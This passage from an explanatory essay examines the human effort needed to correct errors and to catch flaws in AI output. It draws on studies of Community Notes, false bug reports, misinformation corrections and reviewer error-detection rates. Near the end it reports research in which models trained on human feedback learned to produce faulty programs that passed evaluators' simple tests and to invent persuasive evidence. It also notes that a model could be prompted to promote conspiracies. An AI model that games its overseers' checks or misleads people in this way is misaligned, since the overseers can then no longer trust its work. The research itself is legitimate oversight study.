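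These numbers overstate how many ratings a verdict requires, since popular notes keep collecting ratings after X has shown them. The AI writer also saves ratings by skipping posts that seem unlikely to get a successful note and discarding weak drafts. It can delete a note after only three ratings if a model predicts the note will fail. X encourages this by tying each AI writer's daily limit to its record, measured as the number of notes accepted minus the number rejected, as a share of notes submitted. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500.

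Revising notes jointly with AI has so far taken up people's attention and produced few verdicts. In February 2026, X introduced notes that an AI system drafts and then rewrites in response to contributors' suggestions. The revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8% of the notes reached the public. Of the people who rated a first version, 41% came back to rate the second, so each revision needed approval from a largely new set of raters.

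X could accept notes on less evidence, but that could make the system easier to manipulate. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X has already accepted. With this rule added to its present system, X would have published another 35,945 notes. But five established accounts working together could have pushed through 17.7% of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0% under the present system.

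An accepted note can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues had a series of AI judges check notes that contributors had judged helpful, and 73% passed. The other 27% didn't necessarily contain errors, because the judges also tested relevance and helpfulness and may have made mistakes. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate.

### False vulnerability reports and AI text on Wikipedia

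Easily produced AI text has also added to the work of experts whose job isn't fact-checking. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. In January 2026 they received seven reports within 16 hours, and 20 in the year so far, according to ITPro. None of the seven described a vulnerability. Some identified ordinary bugs, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that dealing with the batch "took a good while".

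Even twenty reports were a burden, because for each false one the developers have to make sure there is no flaw. Reporters also label everything critical in the hope of a reward, as Stenberg explained in a talk covered by LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. So the label can't help the developers decide which reports to read first.

Stenberg first tried to filter the reporters. He asked on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming reduced the problem without ending it. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January. In its notice, which appears in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said rewards gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems. Ending rewards weakens that incentive, but each false report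 still takes as long to check.

A ban on AI would have excluded some useful bug reports. According to the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good reports made with AI help that led to fixes. The developers couldn't tell the good reports from the bad ones by asking how people had written them.

*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Bill Adair, 2026) describes a guideline that Wikipedia's editors adopted in March 2026, which prohibits text from language models in both new and existing articles. The previous rule covered only articles that AI had generated from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The change came after a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Ilyas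 Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, argued that an AI agent can work around the clock and cause more disruption than any human editor.

Under the new rule, an editor who recognises AI text can remove it without refuting each claim in it. That could save a great deal of work, but it also removes whatever was accurate. The rule depends on editors recognising the text, however, and curl's experience suggests that few contributors will admit to using AI.

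### Overseers who can block an output

A paid overseer who can hold back an AI system's work is in a better position than a fact-checker. After a 17-hour delay on X, most readers have already seen the false post. The same delay inside a company holds up a project and costs money, but nobody acts on the error in the meantime. The overseer loses this advantage if the company uses the work before checking it, as it may be tempted to do when the queue of unchecked work grows.

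The low acceptance rate on X is also a poor guide to this kind of oversight. One competent person with the authority to decide can settle a question that on X would need dozens of ratings from people with opposing politics. The overseer can reject work that is too hard to verify, which fact-checkers can't do with a politician's speech. And an employee who rejects a faulty report usually doesn't risk a lawsuit.

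The demand on experts' time carries over to AI oversight much more directly. A paid employee needs as long as a volunteer to rule out a false vulnerability report. With AI note writers, too, faster drafting left notes waiting for people to judge them. An overseer could copy X's quotas and let each AI system submit more work as its record improves. But that record would depend on the overseer's own judgments, so a system whose errors regularly went unnoticed would be allowed to submit more flawed work.

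## What people still believe after a correction

People who remember a correction may still reason as if the error were true, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. Part of refuting an error is undoing what people have built on it, including their own conclusions, which are harder to find than a faulty line of code. Many experiments have measured how much an error still influences people after it is corrected, but researchers disagree about how to combine the results.

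### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a fictional news report about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, psychologists at the University of Michigan, adapted it from a 1988 study, and their 1994 paper, *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, became the usual reference for it. Participants read the report as a series of short messages, without turning back. In an early message, the fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. In the sixth, the police have reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Participants then read about oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain. In the thirteenth message, the police say that the closet was empty.

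Participants next write down what they remember, spend ten minutes on an unrelated task and answer a questionnaire. Some questions cover facts from the report, while others require an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. The researchers count the answers consistent with a fire caused by carelessly stored paint and gas.

*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) reports results for 81 students in a four-group version, a design Johnson and Seifert used again in the 1994 paper. The table shows averages per student.

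| What the group read | Inferences fitting paint and gas | Inferences fitting arson | Direct references to paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| An empty closet from the start, and evidence of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

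The plain correction made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who received it remembered it. Evidence of arson, in the form of gasoline-soaked rags, brought the paint-and-gas inferences down to 2.60, close to the 2.10 of students who had never read about paint or gas. (That group scored above zero because any answer about carelessness counted.) But students who read about the rags still referred directly to the paint and gas almost as often as students who had received no correction.

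Asking people directly what they believe can miss this influence. In another experiment in the same paper, only 13% of 61 students blamed the paint and gas when asked what was responsible for the fire, but nearly 65% treated them as real somewhere in their answers. Those percentages include students who received no correction, so they don't measure continued influence. They do show how far a direct answer can differ from the reasoning in a person's other answers.

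Later versions of the experiment have mostly found a weaker effect. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) gave the story to 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four answers, one of which involved the paint and gas. Those who had read the error and its correction gave the paint-and-gas answers an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, compared with 15.8 for those who had never read the error. An even split would have given them 15.

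In an online version with 78 Americans, a plain correction did clearly reduce references to the paint and gas. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions*, kept each message on screen for at least ten seconds. Laurent and colleagues suspect this made people read the correction more carefully.

How well a correction works also depends on the story. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* compared the warehouse fire with a van crash. Among people who received a plain correction, 65% of those who read about the fire acknowledged the correction but still referred to the error at least once, compared with 22% of those who read about the van crash. The error in the warehouse fire story therefore seems unusually hard to correct, and results from that story probably exaggerate how badly corrections work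 in general.

### A gap in the story and competing memories

One explanation of continued influence is that a correction leaves a gap in the reader's account of what happened. Once readers learn that the closet was empty, nothing in the report accounts for the explosions or the fumes, so readers who have to explain them still use the retracted cause. Evidence of arson helps because it gives them another cause.

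Johnson and Seifert tested whether mentioning paint and gas was enough to produce the same effect. They told one group that a shop across the street sold these goods and that the closet was empty. About 80% of this group remembered what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.13 inferences about paint and gas, compared with 3.40 in the group that had read about the closet and then the correction. The error seems to keep influencing people mainly because it explains something.

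Another explanation is that the error and the correction compete in memory. Laurent and colleagues write that the correction doesn't erase the error, which can come to mind automatically when prompted. To resist the error, the person also has to recall the correction. A question about the closet is likely to bring the correction to mind, whereas a question about toxic fumes may bring only the paint to mind.

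An earlier experiment, reported in *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992), tested whether a faster correction would help. Some students read the correction in the message immediately after the error, and others read it six messages later, after reading about the smoke and explosions. If the error misled people only through conclusions they drew before the correction, the immediate correction should have worked better. But students who received it made 4.0 inferences based on the error, compared with 3.5 among those corrected later and 1.3 among those who never read the error. The small difference between the corrected groups could easily be due to chance. Apparently, people can draw new conclusions from information they already know to be false.

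The two explanations can both be true, since a gap may lead people to look for a cause and they remember the false one. But it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the effect. In later experiments that Laurent and colleagues discuss, some participants never read the original error, only a correction saying that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. They referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read both messages. Connor Desai and Reimers interpreted this as continued influence from the correction's wording. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction might have worked, and that both groups might have thought of paint and gas on their own.

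### How much false belief a correction removes

Researchers compare results from different experiments using a measure called *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). In the French experiment, the averages differed by 5.9 points and the standard deviation was about 8.6, so *d* was 0.69. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person who read the error scored higher than about 75% of those who didn't. In the original version of this comparison, *d* was 1.52.

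Let N be average belief among people who never received a false claim, M the average among those who received it without a correction, and C the average among those who received both. If s is the standard deviation, then:

- the misinformation effect is (M − N)/s
- the *correction effect*, how far a correction lowers belief, is (M − C)/s
- the *persistence effect*, how much false belief remains after a correction, is (C − N)/s

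*Debunking* (2017), a meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues, combined results from earlier studies with 6,878 participants in total. Misinformation effects ranged from 2.41 to 3.08, correction effects from 1.14 to 1.33 and persistence effects from 0.75 to 1.06. Within one experiment, the correction and persistence effects add up to the misinformation effect. The combined figures don't add up exactly, partly because not every study measured all three, but they suggest that corrections removed a little more than half of the false belief.

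A second meta-analysis seemed much more pessimistic. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Their overall effect was 0.19, or 0.11 after they fixed some coding mistakes, and neither figure differed significantly from zero.

Critics objected in 2025 that this number didn't measure whether corrections work. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues argued in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that the meta-analysis had wrongly pooled two different kinds of effect. Joe Simmons of the research-methods blog Data Colada made the same objection in *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), using the example of a dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with minus five for the pounds not lost would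 give an effect of zero, even though the dieter lost weight.

The pooled measure counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative. Suppose belief in a claim averages 30 out of 100 among people who never saw it, 70 among those who did, and 50 among those who also saw a correction. The correction effect is 20 points and the persistence effect is also 20 points, so the average of +20 and −20 is zero, although the correction undid half of the damage. In general, leaving out the division by s, the average is

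((M − C) − (C − N))/2 = (M + N)/2 − C

This equals zero when the corrected group ends up exactly halfway between the other two, so a result near zero means that corrections removed about half of the false belief. If the corrections had had no effect, the result would have been clearly negative.

Simmons separated the effects in the published data and found an average correction effect of 0.48 and an average persistence effect of 0.39, which he entered as −0.39. About 55 of the 75 studies measured correction, about 41 measured persistence, and some measured both. Weighting the averages by these numbers gives (55 × 0.48 − 41 × 0.39)/96, or 0.11, the same as the corrected overall figure. Simmons also warns against quoting even his separate averages, because the studies behind them differ so much.

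Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had never claimed corrections have no effect. By "debunking" they meant eliminating a false belief, and they had defined zero as equal amounts of correction and persistence. Pooling the two effects also let them use more of the data, since only 28% of the experiments had measured both. Their main aim was to find out which circumstances make corrections work better. They estimated the correction effect alone at 0.39, using a different statistical model from Simmons's.

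The critics are right about the main issue, because most readers will take "not successful" to mean that corrections don't work, and the data show that they do. Researchers also disagree about how many readers made this mistake. Butler and colleagues examined 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis and judged that 35% had used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect, whereas Chan and Albarracín counted only six (12%).

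The reply raises a good reason for caution about the correction effect. Results showing ineffective corrections seem to be missing from the published literature, so 0.39 may be too high. Results showing little persistence also seem to be missing, which would make the persistence effect look too large. Even if 0.39 is accurate, it is far below the d of 1.14 to 1.33 in the earlier meta-analysis, probably partly because people already have opinions about vaccines or the climate but know only what the experimenter tells them about an invented warehouse.

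### Whether corrections backfire

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a *backfire effect*, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken. Students read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush hinted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A randomly chosen group read a version that also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons before the 2003 invasion. All the students then rated how much they agreed with a statement that Iraq had possessed the weapons but had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. Conservatives who had read the correction agreed more than conservatives who hadn't.

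Even the original evidence was mixed. In a second study, a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired among conservatives. But the weapons correction no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole, and a correction about stem cell research didn't backfire among liberals. The wording of the first study may also have contributed to its result, because a student could accept that nobody had found any weapons and still agree that Iraq had hidden them.

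Much larger studies then failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire on any topic. Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer suggested in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020) that unreliable measurement might explain many apparent cases. People don't answer the same question identically each time, so some will rate a claim higher after a correction by chance.

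Corrections might also backfire by repeating errors and making them more familiar, if people mistake familiarity for truth. This should be most likely when someone first encounters a false claim in its correction. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested that situation and found no backfire immediately or a week later, although they found mixed evidence of it when readers had reason to doubt the correction. van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, call backfire effects "fairly rare". Fear of backfire is therefore a poor reason to leave an error uncorrected.

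### How quickly corrections fade

Corrections are much more likely to fade than to backfire. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with about 350 Americans each. Participants rated the accuracy of 48 true and false headlines from 1 to 4, saw corrections for most of the false ones, and rated the headlines again straight away. They rated them a third time after a week in one experiment and after a month in the other.

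Each kind of correction lowered belief immediately, but belief then partly returned. Psychologists call this partial return *belief regression*. After a month, participants still believed the corrected headlines less than uncorrected false ones.

Regression was closely tied to forgetting. When participants were certain, both at first and a month later, that they had seen a correction, their belief stayed well below its starting level. When they were certain at first but not a month later, it returned roughly to its starting level. In a few cases where participants weren't certain at either time, belief ended up higher than before the correction. The correction may not have caused this apparent backfire. People may be more likely to forget corrections to headlines they find plausible, and repetition can raise belief in a headline even without a correction.

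In two experiments with 6,983 people, Chae, Groeling and Song found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but that the effects had largely disappeared within two weeks (*Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, 2026). The second experiment tested "accuracy reminders", short interventions that brought the correction back to mind, and found that they made the correction's effect last significantly longer. Other corrections last much longer without reminders. For example, van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which corrections were still partly effective up to two years later.

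When the effect of a correction fades, the correction has to be repeated, which adds to the work of refuting the error. Reminders take much less work than the original investigation, since nobody has to establish the facts again. But somebody has to know who saw the error and reach those people more than once.

### What a correction should contain

The experiments support giving people something to believe in place of the error. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) varied how directly a correction referred to the error and whether it offered an alternative explanation. A direct correction with no alternative lowered the average misinformation score by 1.92 points compared with no correction. Adding an alternative increased the reduction to 2.53. A vague correction with an alternative worked almost as well, lowering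 the score by 2.51, but had no effect without one.

Corrections should usually state both the false version and the true one. Wahlheim and colleagues compared corrections that repeated a false detail and labelled it false, corrections that gave only the true detail, and corrections that did both. Giving only the true detail worked least well at first. Labelling the false detail alone initially worked as well as the full correction, but lost much of its advantage within a month. The full correction produced the lowest belief in the false details after both a week and a month, and people remembered it best. It also stayed on screen for 16 seconds instead of eight, which may partly explain its success.

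Detailed corrections generally seem to work better, but the evidence is less clear than the usual advice suggests. The *Debunking* meta-analysis found larger correction effects in studies with more detailed corrections, but also larger persistence effects. The detail may not have caused either difference, because the studies may have differed in other ways. For example, researchers may have written longer corrections for more stubborn errors. The meta-analysis also found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons to believe the false claim. Errors in a professional's work may therefore be harder to correct, because professionals often have to explain and defend what they accept.

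As long as a correction contains the key elements, its presentation seems to matter little. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which format made no considerable difference when those elements were present. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, explaining how the error arose did not make corrections more effective either. People who write corrections can therefore spend less time on layout and more on finding out what is true, which usually takes the most effort. After a fire, for example, one inspection may show that a closet was empty, while finding the cause could take weeks.

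Warning people in advance can avoid some of the work of correcting errors. *Prebunking* teaches people about a false claim or misleading technique, and why it is wrong, before they encounter it. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend it as the first line of defence. One warning about a common technique can cover many false claims, whereas a fact-check covers only one. The effects of prebunking also fade, but they have lasted at least a week, and three months or more with reminders.

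### Refutation by conversation

Until recently, tailoring a refutation to one person's reasons for a belief required an expert's time. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether AI could do this work. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation, while a control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

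The conversations lowered belief by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. About a quarter of the believers no longer leaned towards the theory afterwards. Belief was still just as low two months later, whereas the effects of ordinary fact-checks fade. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

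The 20% figure is not directly comparable to corrections that remove half of a false belief, because the participants already held their beliefs, some for years, and had their own arguments for them. In most experiments on continued influence, people learn the error and its correction within the same hour.

Follow-up studies indicate that the conversations reduce belief mainly through the evidence they present. In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions, and the conversations stopped reducing belief when the model wasn't allowed to use facts and evidence. In another 2025 study, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. Their belief fell about as much as that of participants who knew they were talking to an AI, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a special trust in machines.

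These dialogues greatly reduce the work of one part of refutation, answering a particular person's arguments. The person must still be willing to spend several minutes in conversation. The participants were paid volunteers, whereas people who believe a false claim often avoid its correction, as van der Linden and colleagues point out. The model could also draw on extensive published material about well-known conspiracy theories. It would have no such material about a new error in a company's unpublished analysis.

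AI can also make false beliefs easier to create. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. The model raised belief when told to argue for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against one. Its standard safeguards did little to prevent this. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories. An overseer can't rely on that instruction if the AI system is mistaken about what is accurate or is trying to mislead.

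### Stopping an error before people rely on it

An overseer who blocks a faulty output before anyone reads it prevents most of these problems. In the warehouse experiments, an immediate correction worked no better than a delayed one, and only people who had never read the error reasoned without it. If an AI system's report contains a false explanation and the overseer removes it before sending the report to ten colleagues, none of them has anything to unlearn. If the overseer notices it a week after sending the report, all ten need a correction, and some may have drawn further conclusions that they no longer connect with the report. A Community Note on X usually appears too late to protect readers in this way.

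Blocking a faulty output doesn't protect the overseer, who still has to read the error. Someone who spots a false explanation on page 3 may still use it to make sense of page 20. This would add to any tendency to look for evidence that supports a first impression, and it seems most likely when the overseer knows that the explanation is wrong but doesn't know the right one. A second reviewer who sees only the corrected version would avoid the problem, but this would take another person's time. Automated checks that remove faulty outputs before anyone reads them would also avoid it.

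If an error has already spread, the correction should include what was false, what is true instead, and which later decisions relied on the error. Suppose an AI agent blames a server failure on a memory leak, and engineers later rule the leak out. A correction that states only "it wasn't the memory leak" leaves them without an explanation for the failure, like the readers who were told the closet was empty. They may keep working around the leak until somebody finds the real fault.

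The experiments probably overstate the problem for some kinds of work. Participants mostly had to rely on memory and had little reason to get the answer right, whereas an engineer can reread a corrected document before making an important decision. Replacing faulty code also removes its effect on the program, whatever the programmers remember. Continued influence matters more for work whose main product is a belief, such as a research finding or a judgment that an AI system is safe to use.

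## How often people catch errors in AI output

An overseer can block a faulty output only after noticing the fault. In several experiments that put people in the overseer's position, they commonly missed at least half of the errors, even though they knew to look for them.

### Checking a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, however they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each person's four. Half of the participants also began by reading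 two arguments the model had written, one for each answer.

Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These scores are a poor measure of how well people caught errors, because someone who accepts every answer scores 75% and catches none. *Over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, was common. Each participant had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a detection rate of 38%. Even this rate overstates how well people detected errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, and a dozen others involved slips, prior knowledge or no useful information.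 Only 40 participants, or 21%, reached the right answer by drawing contradictions out of the model or piecing its replies together. Judging by the overall score, participants also failed to accept about 100 of the 576 correct answers, which is why they did worse than the model alone.

When the model was wrong, people who had read arguments for both answers were right more often than people who hadn't, and they were not clearly less accurate when the model was right. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but it gives some support for showing overseers the case against an answer as well as the case for it.

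The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model that was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. After about 16 hours of research each, at $17.50 a question, they did no better on average than if they had accepted every answer without checking.

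Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers while doing the research, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even to those who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms that a legal rule exists, for example, may then trust an answer that misapplies it. The participants' research still had some value, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

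Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation, because websites may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, whatever those people believed beforehand. To separate these effects, researchers would need a large group to look into the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people, who averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Choosing the right checker may matter more than the kinds of help the study tested.

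These results are more discouraging than the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy raises scores without anyone detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The message counts are only indirect evidence of this strategy, because hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, and the pattern was absent from the questions about short stories.

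### Following an agent's steps

The overseer of an AI agent usually gets a *trace*, a record of the steps the agent took in carrying out a task. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people find errors in the traces of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

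In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. The trace showed the estimate among many other steps, and participants found the trace long and repetitive. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

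A shorter record can also hide the error. The second study compared three kinds of summary of the trace. When the agent's result was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, and 65% of the time with a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of this gap. Participants who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's approach looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart can show that an agent went to a sensible website without showing that it misread the page.

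For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links from each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each checked four results with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the results were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgments out of 48. Participants wrongly rejected two fewer correct results with the new display, but the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display.

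Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence in that judgment was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The green ticks beside requirements may partly explain this, because the display ticked a requirement whenever the trace described it as met, even if it wasn't. A company that measured only how quickly its staff approved or rejected an agent's work would have counted this display as an improvement. All these figures are imprecise because there were so few participants.

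### Planted errors in peer review

Scientific journals provide much larger tests, in which researchers plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers report. *The Peer Review Process* describes an early one from 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

The largest test involved 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed which errors they found and whether training helped. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, the test used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, the reviewers found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%.

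Reviewers can miss central flaws as well as details. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an earlier study in which 68% of reviewers did not notice that an invented paper's results did not support its conclusions.

The counts may understate what reviewers noticed, since someone who finds one fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the rest. Journals also use more than one reviewer. If each of three reviewers independently had a 30% chance of finding an error, at least one would find it 66% of the time. The actual rate is probably lower, because experts often overlook the same errors. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

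Low detection rates make a clean review of AI-written research less reassuring. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira report that within weeks their agents produced research notes, drafts and proofs that would take the two of them months to review. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. But a typical BMJ reviewer would miss a paper's only major error about 70% of the time. Gusev and Bernal Neira may well have read more closely than a volunteer reviewer does, and a computer has verified some of the proofs, which removes most of the doubt about those.

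### Rare errors are easier to miss

Errors were common in these experiments. A quarter or half of the AI answers were wrong, and the BMJ papers had nine major errors each. Someone overseeing a good AI system might see hundreds of correct outputs for every faulty one, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. In the first of these experiments, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport screeners, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*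 notes. In cancer screening and baggage checks, well under 1% of cases contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

People seem to miss rare targets partly because they adapt to how rarely targets appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets become rare, searchers are less willing to report one, decide more quickly that nothing is there, and look at fewer of the objects in each image. These habits save effort in the 99 cases out of 100 where there is nothing to find.

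Suppose the figures from Wolfe's experiment applied to people checking 1,000 AI outputs. If half of the outputs were faulty, people would miss 35 of the 500 faults. If 1% were faulty, they would miss three of the ten. The missed faults are *escaped errors*, meaning errors that an overseer accepts because nobody checked them or nobody noticed them. Fewer errors would escape from the more accurate system. But its errors would be 50 times rarer and its escaped errors only about 12 times rarer, because people would be about four times as likely to miss each one. This is still a large improvement for routine work, but it is much less reassuring if a single escaped error could be disastrous.

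Reading a report differs from searching an image, so the effect could be larger or smaller. But the habits that cause it, approving by default and stopping early, seem just as likely in someone who has read 200 sound reports in a row. The errors that remain in a more accurate system may also be harder to recognise, if developers fix the obvious kinds first. In that case, detection rates would fall even among people who stayed alert.

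The effect has proved hard to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had got them right. An employer could imitate this by planting known errors among an AI system's outputs. But the bursts also produced more false alarms, which take time to dismiss.

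### Whether training makes errors more convincing

Detection rates could also fall if training on human approval teaches a model to produce errors that people overlook. An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) appeared to show this. The researchers trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or with a substitute for it, and then asked people to judge the models' answers. In one task, the models answered questions about long passages, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the models wrote programs, and ten students could run each program and had ten minutes to judge it.

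People approved of the trained models' work more often than before, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the work was hardly any more accurate. They also accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages | Predicted ratings of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
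| Questions about passages | Predicted preferences of ordinary chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The change may have come from how the trained model wrote its programs. Before the main experiment, Wen and colleagues found that students usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, its faulty programs often passed every test that a student wrote. They were also more tangled, so students relied more on tests and less on reading the code. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests. On the passages, the trained models invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted themselves less.

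Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original study's code for their review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. They argued that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward answers that only looked good. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the longer version of their review, they still accept that training a model on human feedback gives it an incentive to mislead the people who provide it.

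The 2024 results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect. They may still indicate how much harder errors become to catch when training goes wrong, because the faulty answers did fool the people who accepted them. The program experiment shows a plausible way for training to favour faults that reviewers' usual checks miss.

### Errors that later steps rely on

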